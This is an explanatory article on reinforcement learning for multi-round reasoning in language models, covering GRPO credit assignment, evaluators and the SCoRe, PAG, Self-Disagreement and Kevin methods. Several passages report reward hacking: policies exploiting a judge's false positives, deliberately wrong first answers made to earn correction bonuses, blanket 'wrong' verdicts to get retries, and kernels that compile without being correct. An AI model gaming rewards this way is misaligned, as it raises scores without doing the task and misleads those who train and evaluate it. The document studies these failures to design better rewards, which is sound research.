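# Quality evaluation as a reinforcement learning signal for multi-round reasoning in language models

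## How rounds of reasoning are scored in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions numerical rewards and making well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it to improve reasoning. The model works on a mathematics problem or a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to favour high-scoring outputs. The model answers once in the simplest setup, while in multi-round reasoning it gets feedback or checks its answer and then tries again, in some settings for dozens of rounds.

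This kind of training has two main difficulties. One is credit assignment, which means deciding how much each part of the work contributed to the result. The other is keeping the score accurate while training pushes the model to raise it. Most of the effort goes into credit assignment when a reliable checker exists, such as an answer key or a set of program tests. If another model gives the score, whether that score is reliable becomes the more pressing question.

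### A question in two rounds

Suppose a model is asked how many minutes a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15. The model counts 20 minutes to 10:00, another 180 to 13:00 and another 15 to 13:15, but gives the total as 205. When prompted to check its work, it redoes the sum, correctly writes 215, and stops.

Each of the two complete outputs is a round (many papers say "turn"). A step is a segment of reasoning within a round. The first round above has four steps, and only the last is wrong. Each step is made up of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. The trajectory is the whole sequence, including both rounds and the message between them.

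Researchers call the model in training the policy and write it π. Given the text so far, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the notation of *AgentOPSD* (2026), a paper on credit assignment, the policy at round k has the history sₖ in front of it and produces the output aₖ, after which the surroundings return an observation oₖ: a test result, a search result, a request to check the sum. A trajectory of K rounds is then

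τ = (s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_K, a_K, o_K)

and an evaluator attaches a reward R(τ) to it, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares the training objectives for single answers and multiple rounds. Training on a single answer maximises the expected reward of that answer, while training over several rounds maximises the expected sum of rewards along the trajectory, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If the evaluator scores only the end result, every term in the sum except the last is zero.

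### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, because almost every attempt at an easy problem earns it but few attempts at a hard one do. Training therefore uses the advantage, which measures how much better an output scored than some baseline. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the output more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly.

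An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second model that learns to predict rewards and is often about as large as the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dispensed with that second model. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of G outputs for the same question, scores them all, and compares each one with its siblings:

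advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an output receives that output's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. To keep the changes small, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability much beyond a set range around its value at sampling time, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model.

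Suppose four trajectories on the train question receive final rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and each reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one trajectory had succeeded, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The success would then have an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly than a common one.

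If every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, each reward equals the group mean and the reward part of the update is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of the group's rewards also scales the update for that question. It is largest for an evenly split group and zero for a unanimous one. A group of size G is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the policy's chance of success. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about two in three groups of eight are unanimous. Outcome scores therefore often provide no training signal on hard problems.

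Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO, another variant, discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward. Neither change affects how credit is distributed within a trajectory, where the problems with multi-round reasoning begin.

### One number for every round

Each of the four trajectories now has two rounds, separated by the same request to check the work. The last two columns show what the advantages would be if an evaluator scored each round separately and compared it with the same round in the other trajectories.

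| Trajectory | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final reward | GRPO advantage, both rounds | Round 1 scored separately | Round 2 scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | right | wrong | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | wrong | wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | right | right | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

In trajectory B, the model correctly answered 215 and then changed its answer to 205. GRPO makes the whole trajectory less likely, including the correct first answer. In trajectory A, it makes the wrong first answer more likely because the second round corrected it. Both problems occur in practical settings. *TACO* (2026), on models that call tools, describes a correct early call that is penalised in training because a later call made the final answer wrong. *MTDrive* (2026), on autonomous driving, describes a poor first round that is rewarded because the sequence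 as a whole scored well.

Sharing one advantage across all rounds works because of averaging. Correct first answers usually lead to correct final answers more often than wrong ones do, so over many groups the updates to the first round tend to favor correct answers. However, sharing the advantage adds noise, which grows with the number of rounds. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) judges the shared advantage workable for a single chain of reasoning. Models that use tools may go through 10 to 100 rounds or more, and one wrong call at round 3 then leads to the same penalty for that call and for dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang estimates that with 100 rounds and a right-or-wrong reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly a hundredth of what it is with one round.

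Some multi-round versions of GRPO also compute the mean differently. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes one that copies each trajectory's reward to all its rounds and averages over the rounds, so longer trajectories count more. If A and D stop after two rounds while B and C run to three, four of the ten rounds have a reward of 1. The mean drops to 0.4 and the advantages become about +1.22 and −0.82, but all the rounds of B still have the same advantage.

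*RTPO* (2026) spells out a deeper objection. Comparing sibling trajectories is fair when they start from the same state, as they do at round 1, where they have the same question. By round 2, trajectory A has already given a wrong answer and D a right one, so the final reward mixes the quality of the present round with the state it inherited and the luck that followed. The last column of the table has the same problem. D gets +1 for leaving a right answer alone and A gets +1 for finding a mistake, though the second is presumably harder. Scoring rounds separately fixes the crude error in trajectory B but doesn't settle what each round should be compared with.

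### Where the score can go

An outcome reward is based only on the final result. It requires nothing more than a way to check that result, and *VeriGate* (2026) calls it reliable and hard to exploit as long as the checker is trustworthy. However, it provides little information about which parts of the work helped. It can also reward a right answer reached through wrong reasoning, such as two errors that cancel out.

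A turn-level reward goes to a single round. *MTDrive* scores every round, normalises the scores within each round across the group, and gives the resulting advantage only to that round's tokens, as in the last two columns of the table. Turn-level rewards require an evaluator that can assess unfinished work. This is fairly easy when the model makes repeated attempts at one answer, because the evaluator can check each attempt. But a search query in the middle of a long investigation may have no right answer to check against. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) uses feedback from tool execution, but a search can run without error and return nothing useful.

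Designers must also choose whether a round earns credit for what comes after it. If each round keeps only its own score, trajectory A's first attempt counts as a failure, even if it laid out the calculation in a way that made the error easy to find. If rounds also get credit for later scores, a failed attempt that helped a later round is rewarded, but so is one that didn't help and merely preceded a success.

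A process reward applies to a single step within a round and usually comes from a process reward model, which developers train to score steps. Shao and colleagues describe a version of GRPO in which this model scores every step of every output in the group. The procedure normalises all these scores together, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and the steps after it. Suppose the four steps of the first round on the train question have normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5. The tokens of the first step then receive 0, those of the second −0.5, those of the third −1, and those of the fourth, which contains the faulty calculation, −1.5. The penalty is largest at the mistake, but the third step is also penalised despite being correct, because its total includes the score of the faulty step after it.

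Finer-grained scores provide more information for training, but they are harder to produce. The evaluator must identify where each step begins and ends, and judge whether a line of reasoning is sound before its outcome is known.

### Three kinds of evaluator

The simplest evaluator is a program that compares a final mathematical answer with a stored one or runs tests on code. It takes little compute and always scores the same answer the same way, but it only works for tasks where people can write an answer key or a test suite. Its typical error is rejecting correct work. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that expects 1/3 and rejects 12/36. On the train question, "3 hours 35 minutes" could be rejected in the same way. A program can also accept incorrect work, since a test suite that misses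 a case will pass code that fails only on that case.

Developers can instead train a model to predict scores. A scoring model can grade work that no simple rule covers, and can grade it step by step, but it needs a large set of labelled examples. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists several weaknesses of these models. Many output a score without explaining it. Those trained to grade each step separately may give high scores to later steps that build on an early mistake. The most serious weakness is that, as the policy trains, its outputs become less like the examples the scoring model learned from, so the scoring model has to extrapolate. Shao and colleagues address this by continuing to train the scoring model on new outputs from the policy.

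The remaining option is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess an output. It needs no separate training. Some judges also receive the correct answer and mostly check whether the output matches it. *SearchArt* (2026) applies fixed rules first and uses a judge of this kind only when the rules are inconclusive, for instance because the same entity has two names. *SearchArt* accepts a less stable reward in exchange for this flexibility.

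A reference-free judge has no correct answer to compare with. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), the judge gets a mathematics problem and a proposed solution and has to reply Yes or No to whether the final answer is correct. The reward depends on how strongly the judge favours Yes over No. Wang objects that such judges score plausibility rather than correctness, and a solution with three correct lines and a wrong total can still be quite plausible. Cai and colleagues point to a cruder weakness, that judges accept wrong answers more readily when the answers open with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

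Rules, separate models and the policy itself can each, in principle, score a step, a round or a whole trajectory. For example, tests can run after every round, and a judge model can grade one step or the whole trajectory. Pan and colleagues rate the risk that training will exploit the evaluator as low for rules, medium for separate models and high for self-grading. That ordering seems right in general, though training can still exploit anything a rule doesn't check.

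### False positives and reward hacking

An evaluator's false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right outputs it rejects. Cai and colleagues write these rates as ρ₀ and ρ₁ and calculate how they affect the average reward. With ρ₀ = 0.2 and ρ₁ = 0.1, right answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. In this analysis, evaluator errors weaken the training signal without reversing it as long as the two rates add up to less than 1, because right answers still receive the higher average reward.

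The calculation assumes that errors are random and don't depend on the output's content. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real evaluators violate this assumption. This matters because a policy can learn the pattern in errors that depend on content.

GRPO can reinforce wrong answers when the evaluator makes a mistake. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong, but the evaluator accepts one of them. The accepted answer receives an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would have received, and the other three receive −0.58 each. A perfect evaluator would have given all four a zero, and the group would have had no effect. On questions that the policy can hardly ever solve, most of the groups that produce an update may be like this one. Whatever made the wrong answer acceptable becomes more common in the next batch, so the evaluator accepts more of that batch.

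Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the evaluator's score without doing the task better. Ordinary training updates can produce it without any intention on the model's part. An evaluator's false-positive rate can also change during training, because the policy starts to produce different kinds of wrong answers. Suppose a judge catches every careless mistake and misses every polished one. If 10 in 100 wrong answers are polished before training, its false-positive rate is 10%. If training raises that share to 90 in 100, the rate rises to 90%, even though the judge is unchanged. A low false-positive rate measured before training is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low later.

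The training score won't reveal the problem either, because it rises whether or not the problem is present. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that testing the finished model with a judge from the same family as the one that supplied the rewards would be circular. It recommends using an unrelated judge, a held-out set of cases for human assessment, or a proxy task that a program can verify.

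## Rewarding a corrected second attempt (SCoRe)

The train question has the same format as SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), a method that Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They wanted a single model to correct its own answers without outside help. The model answers a problem, gets a message that begins "There might be an error in the solution above", and answers again. The message is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to work out for itself whether anything needs changing. An answer key supplies the rewards during training, but the model can't consult it afterwards.

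In one example from the SCoRe paper, the model had to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The model correctly reduced the problem to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, then wrongly gave the remainder of 192 as 1. On the second attempt it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, got 24, and gave the correct remainder of 3.

### Why training on examples failed

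Before any such training, asking Gemini 1.5 Flash for a second attempt lowered its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues tested the model on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. It got 52.6% right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

The obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts. The researchers built their examples from the model's own outputs in two ways. For STaR, they sampled many two-attempt trajectories and kept those in which a wrong answer became right. For Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong solution with a right one to the same problem, as though the second corrected the first. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model when to keep an answer.

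| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Pair-SFT did best, but its second attempt was only 1.8 points better than its first. Most of its advantage over the untrained model came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and it corrected hardly any more wrong answers. STaR on its own made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones. Adding right-to-right examples prevented this, but the model then corrected fewer wrong answers than it had before training.

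Part of the trouble was distribution shift, a mismatch between the mistakes in the training examples and the mistakes the trained model makes. As Pair-SFT training continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from the original model, including attempts at problems it had not trained on, but worse at correcting its own. The same mismatch appeared in programming with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs for HumanEval, a set of coding problems, accuracy fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second.

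The other problem was behaviour collapse. The model learned to give the best first answer it could and then repeat it with few or no changes. The researchers measured how much text changed between attempts and found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

### Two stages of training

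Reinforcement learning deals with distribution shift because the policy trains on the mistakes in attempts it has just produced, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts became more accurate without the gap between them growing, and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

Their explanation is that two strategies can score equally well on the training problems. The model can learn to find and fix mistakes, or it can learn to answer correctly the first time and copy the answer. Only fixing mistakes helps when the first answer to a new problem is wrong, but the training reward doesn't favour it. Copying is presumably also easier to learn, since the original model's second attempt already tends to resemble its first.

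SCoRe therefore splits training into two stages. In Stage I, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The policy can't raise its score by improving its first answers, so it has to improve its second ones. Stage I gives up the benefit that better first attempts should bring to second attempts, in order to train the model out of copying its first answer before the main training starts.

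Stage II rewards both attempts and relaxes the penalty. Let r₁ and r₂ be the scores of the two attempts, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The reward for the second attempt is r₂ plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where α is a positive constant. The bonus is α if a wrong answer becomes right, −α if a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 otherwise. Kumar and colleagues used α = 10, but α = 2 makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

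| First to second attempt | Reward for second attempt | Sum over both attempts | Sum if the first attempt also earns α·r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong to right | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| right to right | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right to wrong | −2 | −1 | 1 |

### Whether a bad first attempt pays

The highest sum in the third column is 3, for a wrong answer that the model then corrects. Being right both times gets 2. If the model always keeps a right answer, a deliberate mistake gives a higher total on average whenever the model can fix it more than two times in three. At α = 10 the threshold falls to 2 in 11, or about 18%, and a mistake that the model made on purpose should be easy to fix.

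Kumar and colleagues avoid this in SCoRe by giving each attempt only its own immediate reward instead of the sum. This amounts to a discount factor γ of 0 between rounds. The tokens of the first attempt receive r₁, and only the tokens of the second receive the bonus. The tokens of a wrong first answer therefore receive no reward, even if the second attempt corrects it. The drawback is that a first attempt also gets no credit for helping the second.

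If later rewards counted towards the first attempt, its tokens would receive r₁ + γ(r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)). The r₁ terms add up to (1 − γα)r₁, so for a given final result, a right first answer lowers the total whenever γα is greater than 1. The researchers tried passing credit back, with γ = 0.8 and α = 1, and found the usual collapse into copying. But γα was only 0.8 in that run, so a right first answer still raised the total, and the run provides little evidence about the exploit. With α = 10 and the same γ, a right first answer would have lowered the total by 7.

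The last column of the table shows another way to close the loophole. If the first attempt also earns α·r₁, the two bonuses add up to α·r₁ + α(r₂ − r₁) = α·r₂. This follows the idea of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Each bonus is the change in some measure of progress, so the total depends only on where a trajectory starts and ends. A wrong first attempt then gains no extra bonus, and it forfeits the ordinary reward for a right one. However, two right attempts now earn the highest total, so the best strategy is once again to answer well the first time and copy that answer. Developers face the same choice about passing credit back to earlier attempts when they reward improvements to code over more rounds, as with the model Kevin.

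With the bonus, the second attempt's reward under Kumar and colleagues' credit rule can be rewritten as (1 + α)r₂ − α·r₁. Because r₁ is fixed before the second attempt begins, the model can then change only r₂. With α = 2, a right second answer is worth 3 points more than a wrong one, whether the first answer was wrong (3 against 0) or right (1 against −2). Averaged over many samples, the bonus therefore has the same effect as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 3, or by 11 at α = 10. This gives the second attempt more weight relative to the first attempt and to the penalties for drifting from the original model. Although Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as a reward for progress, it doesn't give the model a stronger incentive to fix a wrong answer than to keep a right one.

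### What SCoRe achieved

After training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 60.0% of the MATH problems right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. Kumar and colleagues call this 4.4-point gain the first significantly positive result for a model correcting itself without outside feedback. They also describe it as a 15.6-point improvement, because the original model lost 11.2 points between attempts. Most of that improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which this happened fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which the model fixed a wrong answer rose from 4.6% to 5.8%. This rise slightly understates the progress, because the trained model had fewer wrong answers to fix. It fixed 14.5% of them, compared with 9.5% for the original model.

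The code results show repair more clearly. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval, where its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. It fixed an incorrect program on 15.2% of the problems and broke a correct one on 3.0%. Its first attempts were slightly less accurate than the original model's (53.7%), so here the whole improvement came from the second attempt.

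Kumar and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using the MATH problems.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

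Training on single attempts produced the best first answers, but the model still made them worse when asked to revise them. The evidence for the other parts of the method is weaker. On 500 test problems, removing the bonus led to nine fewer correct answers, and removing Stage I led to fifteen fewer.

A second attempt uses computation that could have gone into a fresh answer, so the researchers compared revising answers with sampling more of them. They allowed 32 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. Sampling all 32 independently raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and revising each one once raised it by 10.5. When the model kept revising for up to ten attempts, accuracy rose only slightly after the second and then levelled off, perhaps because the model had trained on only two.

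### Judging the answer before revising it (PAG)

SCoRe requires the model to write a second solution even when the first is right. *PAG* (Policy as Generative Verifier; Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) has the model try again only if it judges its own answer wrong. The model checks the answer step by step and ends with a verdict of "correct" or "wrong". Each attempt and each verdict earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, based on an answer key.

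Training starts from an ordinary instruction-following model, with no warm-up phase like SCoRe's Stage I. Jiang and colleagues say that revising selectively is enough to prevent collapse. To test this, they forced the model to revise after every check, and it quickly stopped changing its answers.

PAG also gives each output only its own reward. The researchers tried three other arrangements, and each taught the model a different bad habit:

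- When rewards from later rounds flowed back to the verdict, the model declared every answer wrong. A false verdict could still pay, because it led to another attempt that might earn a reward.
- When only the last output earned a reward, the model declared every answer correct. It kept improving its first answers, but it no longer revised any of them.
- When the first answer earned no reward of its own but shared in the reward for the verdict, the model came to call almost every answer wrong. Jiang and colleagues explain that an arbitrary first answer is easy to reject correctly, and the model can then earn a further reward by solving the problem properly.

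The last case is an actual example of the deliberately poor first attempt, though it required both a missing reward and credit passed back to the first attempt.

Jiang and colleagues compared PAG with their own version of SCoRe, since the original code wasn't public. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 62.2% on first answers to 65.2% on final answers with PAG, and from 61.9% to 63.9% with SCoRe. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, final accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks averaged 38.3% for PAG and 37.4% for SCoRe. PAG's lead was small on both models. Plain two-attempt training, without either method, reached 64.0% on the smaller model, so their version of SCoRe added nothing there. They used α = 1 for both methods and say that 5 and 10 worked no better. The improvement bonus also made little difference to PAG. Adding it alone lowered final accuracy from 64.7% to 64.4%, and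 accuracy rose to 65.2% only when the researchers also normalised the advantages of answers and verdicts separately.

The clearest gain was in the model's judgement of its own work. The share of correct verdicts rose from 30.3% to 81.7% for the smaller model and from 47.5% to 90.7% for the larger one. The smaller model still accepted about 34% of its own wrong answers and the larger one about 24%, and PAG does not try to repair an answer the model has accepted. The training also needs an answer key to score the verdicts. Proofs have no such key, so self-assessment is harder to reward in DeepSeekMath-V2.

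### Answering an objection (Self-Disagreement)

SCoRe's message hints at an error without giving reasons. A user or another model may give reasons, and those reasons may be wrong. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tested whether models can tell when to keep a challenged answer and when to give it up. It used objections from 17 challengers on each of 327 questions. Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time when it was right and the challenger was wrong, and 84.1% of the time when it was wrong and the challenger was right. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 25.1% and 93.2%. The models seemed to give in to most objections, whether or not the objections were correct.

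Training for accuracy didn't make the model better at keeping right answers when challenged. In one run that rewarded only a single answer, first-answer accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, but the share of right answers the model gave up under challenge also rose, from 31.8% to 38.9%.

Abbasloo and Cheng call their alternative Self-Disagreement. The model first answers a question. In a separate context, it then argues against that answer, whether or not the answer is right, without seeing the answer key. Finally, it returns to its original role, judges whether the answer proposed in the objection is correct, and gives a final answer. A program checks the first answer, the judgment and the final answer. The objection earns no reward, so the model has no incentive to write objections that are easy to dismiss.

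The model earns 1 for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer, and 0.4 for a correct ruling. It loses 0.5 if it abandons a correct answer, or if it starts with a wrong answer and fails to reach the correct one after a correct objection. If the first answer and the objection are both wrong, a correct final answer earns 2 because the model has to find it without help.

| First answer | Objection | Ruling on the objection | Final answer | Total reward |
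|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | reject | right | 2.4 |
| right | wrong | accept | wrong | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | accept | right | 1.4 |
| wrong | right | reject | wrong | −0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | reject | right | 2.4 |
| wrong | wrong | reject | wrong | 0.4 |

GRPO turns the total reward into one advantage for the whole trajectory, so the first answer shares the credit for the correction. This lets the model gain reward by making its first answer worse to leave something to correct, which SCoRe prevents. Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing this behavior in their own code. Under the weights in the table, a wrong first answer can earn at most 2.4, and a right one earns the same if the model defends it. A deliberate mistake therefore gains no extra reward, even if the correction always succeeds. First-answer accuracy did not fall in the reported runs.

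They also trained both models with their own version of SCoRe, keeping its two stages and α = 10. The middle columns below show how often each model's final answer was right.

| Model and training | First answer right, objection wrong | First answer wrong, objection right | Final accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3% | 84.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.1% | 86.1% | 63.1% |
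| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 88.9% | 53.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 25.1% | 93.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 28.9% | 90.2% | 54.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.5% | 55.4% | 67.4% |

Against eleven of the stronger challengers, models trained with Self-Disagreement gave up their correct answers far less often than models trained in other ways. The average gap was 25.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 36.1 on Gemma-2 9B. But the same models also accepted correct objections much less often than before.

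Some of the improvement in overall accuracy therefore comes simply from the models keeping their answers more often, which helps when most objections are wrong. For the untrained Qwen3-8B, about 40% of the test cases paired a right answer with a wrong objection, and only 16% paired a wrong answer with a right objection. Abbasloo and Cheng also ran a fairer test, in which every model received the same first answers and the same objections. When keeping right answers and accepting right objections counted equally, Self-Disagreement beat the untrained Qwen3-8B by 5.1 points and the untrained Gemma-2 9B by 17.2. So the training improved the models' ability to tell good objections from bad, but on Qwen3-8B this gain was much smaller than the 12-point rise in overall accuracy.

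The reward for a correct ruling mainly affected how firmly the model held to its answers. Compared with a version that had to give a ruling but earned nothing for it, the full method kept right answers 6.2 points more often and accepted right objections 7.6 points less often, with no detectable change in the average of the two. Raising the penalty for rejecting a correct objection had the opposite effect, again with little change in the average. The content of the objections mattered more. Training Qwen3-8B against real objections raised its accuracy after a challenge by 5.9 points on nine public benchmarks, compared with 2.7 points when it was trained against a fixed, vague complaint that named no error.

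The comparison with SCoRe needs some caution, because Abbasloo and Cheng tested their own method, Self-Disagreement, against their own version of SCoRe. They trained that version for 250 steps on Qwen3-8B and 100 on Gemma-2 9B, while Kumar and colleagues list 3,000 steps for MATH. Its training included no argued objections, and the test prompt required a ruling in a format used to train Self-Disagreement but not SCoRe. On the nine benchmarks, where each model responded to objections it had written itself, SCoRe still achieved more than half of Self-Disagreement's gain on both models. Its failure on the harder test suggests that training a model to look for its own mistakes doesn't also teach it to resist someone else's bad argument.

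## Scoring every round of code refinement (Kevin)

A correct program can still be improved by making it faster, unlike a correct answer to a mathematics problem. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to keep improving programs over several rounds. The programs are kernels, which carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). Each task starts from a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. The model has to replace the PyTorch operations with its own code in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs, and make the calculation faster without changing the outputs.

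After each round, an evaluation program compiles the kernel, runs it on random inputs and compares its outputs with those of the reference. If they match, the program times the kernel. The model then sees an error message or the measured speedup and writes a new version.

On one task, the trained model, Kevin, wrote a first kernel that ran 1.06 times as fast as PyTorch. Its second didn't compile. In the third round, it reordered the loops to read memory more efficiently, but the speed fell to 0.61 times PyTorch's. In the fourth, it tried the same idea again, got the order right and reached 1.19. The next two rounds made no difference, and the seventh reached 1.93. The third round was a step backwards when judged alone, but the fourth built on it.

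### The score for a kernel

An incorrect kernel scores 0. A correct one scores

S = 0.3 + (running time of the PyTorch program / running time of the kernel)

so a kernel that matches PyTorch's speed gets 1.3 and one that runs twice as fast gets 2.3. Baronio and colleagues chose the 0.3 after small trials. When they gave correctness a weight of 1, the model settled for correct kernels and explored speed too little. With a weight of 0, progress also stalled. They tried rewarding kernels for merely compiling as well, and the model learned to write kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct.

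The researchers trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 180 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. Half the tasks were single operations, such as multiplying matrices, and half were sequences of operations that a good kernel can merge. The researchers tested the model on 20 other KernelBench tasks and 80 new ones that they built in the same way.

They first trained QwQ-32B on single attempts with GRPO. The reward stopped rising after about 50 steps. Many kernels were one small fix away from working but still scored 0, and the model kept to safe kernels that weren't very fast.

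### From one trajectory to several training samples

For the multi-round run, the model produced 16 four-round trajectories for each task. The researchers split each trajectory into four training samples, one per round. In the sample for round 3, the prompt contains the task, the kernels from rounds 1 and 2, a short summary of the changes in each, and the evaluation results. The output to reinforce is the model's round 3 reasoning, new kernel, and summary. The prompt leaves out the full reasoning from earlier rounds, which could reach 50,000 to 100,000 tokens within a few rounds.

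Each task therefore yields 64 samples with separate rewards, and GRPO compares all 64 with one another. This does not determine what reward each round should get.

### Credit from later rounds

Baronio and colleagues rejected two simple schemes. If each round receives only its own score, a slow or broken kernel gets no credit for leading to a fast one. If every round receives the best score in the trajectory, the reward no longer depends on what each round contributed, so a failed experiment after the best kernel would receive as much as that kernel, unless the researchers discarded such rounds and wasted the computation. Using the last score would be worse still, because a model that already has a good kernel may end on a risky attempt that fails.

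They tried two schemes in between. Let rₜ be the score of round t. With a discount factor γ, the reward Rₜ is either a sum over the present and later rounds or a maximum over them:

sum: Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

maximum: Rₜ = the largest of rₜ, γrₜ₊₁, γ²rₜ₊₂, …

Suppose the first kernel fails and scores 0, the second is correct but extremely slow and scores about 0.3, and the third runs 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch and scores 1.5.

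| Scheme | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Best score for every round | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum, γ = 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Sum, γ = 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

With the sum and γ = 0.4, the reward for round 1 is 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.36. With the maximum and γ = 0.8, the reward is max(0, 0.24, 0.96) = 0.96.

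The sum favours a series of good kernels, while the maximum favours a single very good one. Suppose the model has a kernel that matches PyTorch's speed (a score of 1.3) and two rounds left. It can submit equally good kernels in both rounds, or try an ambitious design that fails in round 2 but runs twice as fast as PyTorch in round 3. Under the sum with γ = 0.4, round 2 earns 1.82 for the safe choice and 0.92 for the ambitious one. Under the maximum with γ = 0.8, it earns 1.3 for the safe choice and 1.84 for the ambitious one. The discount also matters, because lowering γ to 0.4 under the maximum makes the safe choice score higher.

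The sum with γ = 0.4 gave weaker first kernels but improved most over eight rounds, while the maximum with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer rounds. One might have expected the maximum with γ = 0.8 to do best with many rounds, which give the model more chances to take risks. The ranking of the four settings is tentative because full training runs took several days, too long for the researchers to make a more exhaustive comparison. They used the sum with γ = 0.4 for Kevin.

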